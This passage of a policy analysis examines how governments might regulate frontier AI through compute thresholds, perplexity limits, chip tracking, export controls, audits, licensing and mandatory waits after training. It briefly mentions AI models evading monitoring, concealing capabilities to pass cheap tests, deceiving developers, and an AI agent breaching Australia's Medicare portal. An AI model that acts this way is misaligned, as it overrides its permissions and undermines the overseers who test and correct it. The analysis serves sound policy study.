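At the faster rate, the compute needed to match the model falls below even the EU threshold after about 15 months. After three years, a developer could train an equally capable model in three months with about 150 H100 chips instead of 32,000, for around $640,000. At the slower rate, it would take about 1,400 chips. Both estimates are averages, and a small model may match a large one on reasoning tests but store fewer facts. At either rate, a fixed threshold covers a given level of ability for only a few years.

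An early example was V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It matched leading American models on many tests, but its training took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he credited rapid progress in algorithms. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), reports that an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure included reinforcement learning. Another user replied that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan had said only "most".

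Most of the year's Claude models were therefore not "frontier models" under California's definition, even though they could do far more than any model that existed when Biden's order set the same threshold. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, the law still covers it as a company, but the law's duties for each new frontier model would not apply to the smaller models.

Lowering the threshold creates a different problem, because it brings in smaller companies. In October 2026 a draft federal bill that reportedly came from Anthropic set it at 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump adviser, warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*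 (2026) reports his argument that established companies could absorb the costs more easily than smaller rivals. At the H100 prices above, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOPs costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise, and the price will fall as chips improve.

The same article puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's figures show that this estimate is at least ten times too high for most of the 2026 Claude models, so the bill would have missed them with a threshold of 10²⁶. Sacks has a point about small developers, but covering only true frontier companies, as he proposes, requires a better way to identify them than compute.

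A compute threshold would have to fall every year to keep covering models with a given dangerous ability, but rise to keep covering only the few richest developers. A revenue test like California's helps limit coverage to rich developers but doesn't help cover dangerous models, since a company with little revenue can still build a capable model.

### Perplexity as an alternative

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most advances in AI draw on a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He therefore wants developers to compare how well their models predict text they have not seen. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*ᵢ at each of *n* positions, its average loss is

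*L* = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and its perplexity is e raised to the power *L*. A lower number means better prediction. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's own computer code. That is a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens each time.

Companies would agree on a level of loss and not go below it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each increase.

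Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. When a better algorithm gets more out of the same number of operations, the perplexity improves and the FLOP count stays the same. But it measures only pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool with serious drawbacks as a limit. He compared it with an index of test results that Anthropic compiles. The scores below come from Radar Digital and from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026):

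| Models | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same | 130, 133 and 140 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan adds that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. He also fears that companies would respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some of its recent incidents.

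In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) also points out that companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their perplexity figures hard to compare. OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In 2026 the pattern reversed. According to Radar Digital, the research organisation METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025, without an equal acceleration in the models' capabilities.

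Kaplan would track perplexity together with a finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last three relate more directly to the danger than FLOP or perplexity does, but officials cannot measure them until the model exists, and measuring them takes judgement. His index is also Anthropic's own, and OpenAI's perplexity scores come from private code. Governments cannot use either as a legal limit until outsiders can reproduce the results.

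### Watching the hardware

Governments can also monitor the computers themselves. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. SB 1047 would have placed a similar duty on owners of large computing clusters, but the governor vetoed it.

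A cloud company can see who pays, how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which is enough to notice a run on 32,000 chips but hardly enough to notice one on 150. The efficiency gains that undermine compute thresholds therefore also undermine monitoring. In a post, BackslashN applies this argument to "Plan A", a proposal to let everyone share new algorithms because governments would be watching every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ operations, unmonitored clusters may already be big enough. A commenter objected that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and guessed that they may still take 10²⁶ operations or more.

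Smuggling is a reason to track individual chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported chips to have location verification.

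The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on timing. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. A server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, so the chip could not pass for one in Singapore unless its owner extracted the key and used it there.

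Nvidia has built optional software of this kind, but it opposes any requirement for a "kill switch" that could disable chips remotely. It cited the Clipper chip of 1993 as a warning that built-in access creates a weakness that attackers can exploit. Nvidia has an interest in selling chips without conditions, but its objection to remote shutdown is sound. The objection is much weaker for a location check, which gives nobody control over the chip.

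A chip's location does not reveal what it is calculating or who is using it over the internet. GAO's experts raised the first of these problems about computers in 2000. To address it, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log every job its chips perform and publish how much of its computing goes to improving its models, serving customers and other work. In their example, a company that slowed down would cut the share for improving models from 66 to 20 percent. They concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but believe stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent.

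Anthropic has begun to publish similar figures voluntarily in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and promises to let outside evaluators check them. Such records would also show the many small experiments that lead to better algorithms, and no threshold for a single training run can detect those experiments.

### Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has also tried to keep the most powerful chips out of China. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its leading chips but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

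A year later the government dropped the connection limit and relied mainly on total processing performance, with a main limit of 4,800. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a rating of about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China with a rating of about 2,400. It was slow for training but had plenty of fast memory, which made it good at running trained models.

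The policy then changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20, and in July it said it would grant them. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has about the same rating as the H100, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

The controls also let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres over the internet, because renting a chip abroad does not export it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the government's response, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, so sellers have to find out who their customers supply.

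Some evidence suggests that the controls slow Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost foreign computing entirely. Both companies have a reason to complain about the controls, but these statements reveal a weakness that neither would want to advertise.

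### The cost of reporting and the cost of denial

Requiring a company to report what it does costs far less than forbidding it to sell or buy. When the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in 2024, it expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total burden at about 5,000 hours a year. Assuming $200 an hour to allow for lawyers and engineers, that comes to $1 million, or about $67,000 per company. The estimate covers the reports but not the safety tests they describe, and it may be low because the department wanted the rule. Even if the cost were ten times as high, each company would pay less than 1 percent of the price of one 10²⁶-operation training run.

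The best-known high estimate of the cost of AI rules came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies. In 2021 it predicted that the EU AI Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), whose research the estimate relied on, objected that the estimate took a cost meant for a small share of high-risk uses and applied it to all AI. CEPS had an interest too, since it had helped write the Commission's cost study. The estimate also predates the Act's compute threshold, so it does not include the cost of that threshold.

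Denying chips to buyers costs suppliers billions of dollars. After the H20 decision of April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion and told investors to expect $8 billion less revenue in the following quarter. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so these figures are more reliable than a lobbying estimate. But as with encryption, lost revenue is not the same as economic harm, because the factories could make other chips for waiting customers. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who had no commercial interest in the result, found that US export controls on Chinese firms had reduced the market value of those firms' American suppliers by about $130 billion. Their study covered controls on many technologies besides AI chips.

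Some of the cost of export controls may come later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years and that the controls had spurred local competitors. China was subsidising its chip industry before the controls, so they cannot be the only cause of those competitors' growth.

Reporting and denial have different break-even probabilities. Suppose that reporting costs $1 million a year and would avert only a thousandth of a $100 billion disaster, by drawing officials' attention to the danger slightly sooner. Reporting would then save $100 million if the disaster were coming, so it is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 1 percent a year. If denial costs $10 billion a year, that chance would have to exceed 10 percent, even if denial averted the entire loss. This calculation leaves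 out the military advantage over China, which supporters of chip controls also count. Even so, someone could think the evidence justifies reporting but not denial.

### Where the computer speed limits are a guide

AI chip controls closely resemble the old limits on computer exports. Both rate hardware by its theoretical speed, adjusted for the length of the numbers it handles. In both cases, the government let China buy more powerful hardware without showing what China could do with it. Buyers could get around the old limits by linking permitted computers, and DeepSeek did much the same with permitted chips. The main difference is that today's controls are more likely to work, because a handful of companies design the leading AI chips and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them, whereas the desktop computers of 1999 contained chips that were on sale almost everywhere.

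Unlike the earlier export limits on computer speed, FLOP thresholds count the total computation that goes into a model, so a developer cannot avoid them by spreading the work over many small computers. The speed limits went out of date because harmless computers exceeded them. FLOP thresholds have that problem too, as cheaper computing brings in small developers, but they also miss powerful models that need less computation, which is worse for safety. A badly set FLOP threshold has milder consequences, however, because a company that crosses it mostly has to report and test, whereas a manufacturer whose computer was too fast could lose the sale.

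The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member governments. Starting in 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it. A similar arrangement kept MTOPS, an old measure of computer speed, in use long after it was outdated.

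## Licensing, audits and mandatory waits, 2023 to 2026

A compute threshold determines which developers a law covers, but the burden on them depends mostly on what the law requires. Publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents takes some staff time. Independent audits and tests cost more and give outsiders access to a company's secrets. Requiring permission to release a model, or even to train one, is the heaviest burden because officials can then stop the work. By December 2026, three American states had passed laws that require disclosure or audits, but a permission requirement was still only a proposal in the United States.

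### Disclosure and audits in three states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

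Neither law lets officials stop a model, so overestimating a threat would cost companies little. But each company writes its own framework and can make its promises vague, which makes them easier to keep. California also defines an incident narrowly. Except in certain cases where a model deceives its developer, an incident generally has to kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe. The OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal probably would not have counted.

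Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can discover that a company has ignored its own framework, which nobody can learn by reading the framework. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues had recommended a similar "trust but verify" approach for California, along with legal protection for outsiders who test models. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, so their costs and findings are still unknown.

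### Licensing proposals from Altman to Amodei

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence from a company that broke its safety standards. He also proposed independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified at the same hearing, wanted government to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

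Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Some of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. They gave three reasons why government could not simply respond after harm occurred: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people are using it, and a released or stolen model can spread quickly. They recommended safety standards, registration and some means of enforcement, and discussed licences as one option. They also acknowledged that regulation could slow useful innovation and that large companies might shape it to their own advantage.

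Licensing then lost support. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which was milder than licensing, and by May 2025 Altman was warning senators against requiring government approval before a release. China, the main exception, has made companies submit public chatbots for a security review since 2023, though officials look mainly at political content.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic revived the idea in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws. By 2026, Amodei considered the risks clear enough for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under his proposal, outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: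 cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

Casper and colleagues recommend this order, with process rules first and limits once there is evidence. But Amodei's main evidence was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. He wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far behind. By that account, the evidence supported a power to block models because of one of the four dangers, but it was still incomplete for the other three.

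Amodei also complains in the essay that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. He lists drugs among the models for regulating AI but thinks drug regulation is too slow for the medicines AI will help discover. These views are consistent if AI is much more dangerous than a new medicine, but they leave open how an AI agency would avoid the same delays.

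### The plan of November 2026

Congress began to consider similar powers that autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a September Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This safeguard is weak because a company that dislikes one evaluator's findings could hire another the next time.

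On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for more regulation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026), in the investor newsletter *AI*, details the five principles Amodei wants in law for companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, as bank examiners do. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Finally, an agency could stop a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

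The wait, which Amodei suggests might last 60 to 90 days, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems without human guidance. Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use to improve their models. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers limits based on capability because they reward companies for making models safer, not just for slowing down.

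The November plan differs from the October draft in several ways:

| | October draft bill | November plan |
|---|---|---|
| What government could block | Release or use | Release, internal use or training |
| When it could do so | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | When safeguards do not match the model's abilities |
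| State laws | Overrides some of them | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

Parekh calls the combination of testing and capability limits "something close to a license to train". This power is much broader than the one in the October draft, because officials could stop a model that posed no imminent danger. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help a company challenge a decision, but it would not give officials a standard for how much safety is enough at a given level of ability.

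Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety researchers may use it. The company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protection against theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits on the same day. According to Parekh, it includes no government role, waiting period or enforcement, whereas Altman wanted a licensing agency in 2023.

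### Regulatory capture and small developers

David Sacks, who had attacked the compute threshold in Anthropic's October draft, called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September he had told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, is much less friendly to AI companies but shares some of Sacks's suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

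Anthropic has an interest in the rules, but whether a mandatory wait would help it depends on how Congress words the law. If the law compares a new model with the best in the industry, only the leading company has to wait, and its rivals catch up. If it compares the model with the same company's previous one, every frontier company waits and their ranking changes little, which would suit whoever is ahead. Licences raise the same concern more strongly, because a newcomer would need approval from an agency whose standards the established companies had helped to write.

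Anthropic's voluntary delay is some evidence that it is sincere, because Amodei considers six weeks a substantial loss in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company can end its delay whenever it likes, and 14 days is much less than the 60 to 90 it suggests for everyone. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed, since Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise shows only that the cost investors expected was not large enough to outweigh the rest of the news.

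The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft welcomed Amodei's September essay within hours, so Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, is only partly right that his proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Their support does not disprove the charge of regulatory capture, since large companies might all benefit from rules that keep smaller ones out.

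The revenue test in state laws is meant to protect small developers. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that start-ups say it does not spare them the burden, and argues that lawmakers should look at what companies experience as well as what a bill exempts. Start-ups could bear costs indirectly, for example if a large customer demands the same documents from every supplier. A revenue test still protects them much better than a licence that every developer needs.

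Sacks would rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a faulty product can sue its maker. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the European Union's strict liability rules for AI start on 9 December 2026. Liability has advantages over a licence because it delays nobody and lets the companies, which know most about their models, decide how to prevent harm. But it works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a court cannot compensate people who have died. Amodei wants liability to continue alongside regulation, so that passing a government test would not protect a company from lawsuits.

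### Matching the test to the risk

Every plan for audits or licences needs tests, and a badly chosen test can waste money or miss the danger. Mougan and colleagues asked how much testing the EU AI Act can require of developers under the three-part proportionality test. Many of these researchers work for the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

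A suitable evaluation has to be informative about a particular risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect changes in what models can do, measure skills that an attacker would need, and follow sound scientific practice. A test that every model passes or every model fails reveals little.

An evaluation is necessary only if no less burdensome test is at least as informative. The burden includes money, computing and staff time, and also intrusion, such as access to secret parts of a model or an interruption to a service. Finally, the regulator asks whether the information is worth that burden, given how dangerous the model seems and how large the developer is. If it clearly is not, the regulator should choose a less burdensome test, even though it is less informative.

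Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions. If a model clearly fails easy tasks, testing can stop, because the model is unlikely to succeed at hard ones. If the results are unclear or worrying, or the test is too easy to be useful, evaluators move on to more realistic and expensive tests until they are confident in their estimate of the risk.

Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests:

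| Test | What the model has to do | Burden | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Find planted flaws after being shown the relevant code | Low | Failure suggests low risk, but success proves little |
| BountyBench | Carry out a wider range of tasks under conditions close to those of security experts | Higher, with several systems to set up | How far the model gets and where it fails |
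| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws | Apparently the highest | A more reliable estimate of the danger |

HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym can all pass the necessity step, because each can supply some level of information more cheaply than the other two. The regulator still has to choose among them, and might require HonestCyberEval for every model, BountyBench if there are signs of higher risk, and CyberGym if doubt remains.

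Testing models in stages could save considerable money. Suppose three successive tests cost $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million (invented figures). If ten models take the first, three go on to the second and one to the third, the total is $1.4 million, compared with $10 million for giving all ten the most expensive test. But this works only if the cheap test rarely clears a dangerous model. It might do so because the testers gave the model too little computing time, or because the model concealed what it could do.

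Stepwise testing would probably save the least on the strongest models. Any model that can break into AISI's hardened Zero Energy network is likely to pass an easy screening test, so evaluators might as well start with the harder tests. Smaller developers with weaker models would benefit most.

The method also leaves the hardest judgement to officials. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how informative a test must be or how to weigh that information against the burden of getting it. A regulator using the method would still have to explain why a less burdensome test was not good enough. American officials never gave a comparable explanation for the 40-bit limit on exported encryption.

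### When would a mandatory wait be worth its cost?

The same question about burden applies to a mandatory wait, and here the break-even formula helps. All the inputs that follow are illustrative. Suppose waits cost $5 billion a year and would avert a tenth of a $1 trillion loss. The break-even probability is then

*p* = *C* / (*rL*) = $5 billion / (0.1 × $1 trillion) = 5 percent a year

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

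| What changes | Cost per year | Share of loss averted | Loss | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 billion | 10 percent | $1 trillion | 5 percent |
| Cheaper wait | $1 billion | 10 percent | $1 trillion | 1 percent |
| Costlier wait | $20 billion | 10 percent | $1 trillion | 20 percent |
| More effective wait | $5 billion | 50 percent | $1 trillion | 1 percent |
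| Less effective wait | $5 billion | 1 percent | $1 trillion | 50 percent |
| Smaller disaster | $5 billion | 10 percent | $100 billion | 50 percent |
| Larger disaster | $5 billion | 10 percent | $10 trillion | 0.5 percent |

A tenfold change in any input changes the threshold tenfold, so the most important disagreements are those with the widest range of plausible answers. The cost is probably the easiest to narrow down. A 75-day wait does not delay the next model by 75 days, because research continues with the older model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days sets the work back by

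*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If a model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 75-day wait sets progress back 25 days. If a year's delay to a new generation of models would cost society $73 billion, those 25 days would cost $5 billion. The setback is about a week if the model speeds up research by a tenth, and 50 days if it triples the speed. The rule therefore causes the longest setback when AI is accelerating its own development most, which is also when Amodei thinks a wait is most needed.

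The size of the loss varies far more. At $5 billion a year, a wait that averted a tenth of the damage could never pay for itself against disasters smaller than $50 billion, so the $1 billion disasters in the October draft could not justify it. For extinction, Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade comes to roughly 1 percent a year, and the same wait would be worth its cost if the loss exceeded $5 trillion. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100 comes to about 0.005 percent a year, which raises the necessary loss to about $1,000 trillion, or eight or nine years of world output. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each, a figure of the kind US agencies use, puts the loss at $80,000 trillion, which exceeds both thresholds.

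For anyone who counts extinction as a possible outcome, even a very low probability of it would justify a pause of two or three months if the pause averted a tenth of the risk. That is a large reduction to expect from so short a pause. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it.

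Some of Amodei's most worried critics think the wait would prevent almost no harm. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day version and supposes that AI might reach an extreme level of capability after six more generations. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement.

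A wait could increase the danger if it let a less careful developer take the lead. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. On the assumptions above, one wait a year would use up 25 days of that lead, and three would use up 75. If a wait increases the expected loss, the share of the loss it averts is negative, and the wait is unjustified however likely disaster is.

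The most important disagreement is therefore about how much the wait reduces the danger, if at all. A larger estimate of the danger strengthens the case for waiting only if the wait reduces it. That could happen if evaluators used the months to find a dangerous flaw that the company would otherwise have built into its next model, or if safety researchers used the new model to improve their methods. If nobody does anything different, the wait only postpones the same risk.

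### The plan compared with earlier rules

If there were too few qualified testers, a 60-day wait for AI could lengthen, as vetting did for army scientists who worked with dangerous pathogens. Congress could prevent this by setting a deadline for the agency as well as the company. As with the notices for computer exports, the wait could end on schedule unless the agency gave a specific reason to extend it. That default suits a wait on research better than a wait on releasing a model, because a company may be unable to take back a model it has released.

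The plan covers only frontier companies and significantly more capable models, so it avoids the worst kind of uniform rule, unlike the select agent rules, which treated all listed pathogens alike until 2012. But a fixed wait would hold up a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one. It would be more proportionate to let test results determine the length of the wait, as Mougan and colleagues let them determine the testing itself. A company whose model clearly lacked every dangerous ability tested for could resume work after a week or two.

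A law also has to define "significantly more capable", and any measure Congress chooses may soon stop working. The measure should be as easy to revise as the recombinant DNA guidelines were, not fixed in law like MTOPS. Bommasani and colleagues recommend having a way to replace the measure itself as well as to update the threshold. For a mandatory wait, Congress could set the purpose and maximum length, and leave the definition to an agency that must review it at least every six months. This gives officials more discretion, so they should have to publish their reasons.

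The swine flu programme had no agreed answer when Russell Alexander asked what evidence would change the plan. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it. This avoids part of the swine flu programme's mistake, but to learn from the experiment, the company would have to decide in advance which findings would justify a longer wait and which would justify ending it.

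Choosing a good condition for ending the rule is hard. Suppose Congress ended it after three waits in a row had uncovered no serious problem. If one model in ten had a serious problem that only the wait would reveal, there would still be a 73 percent chance of three clean results. Ruling out a problem that common with 95 percent confidence would require 29 consecutive clean results, which might take a decade. Officials would learn sooner if they also counted minor faults that testers found during the wait and that the company had missed.
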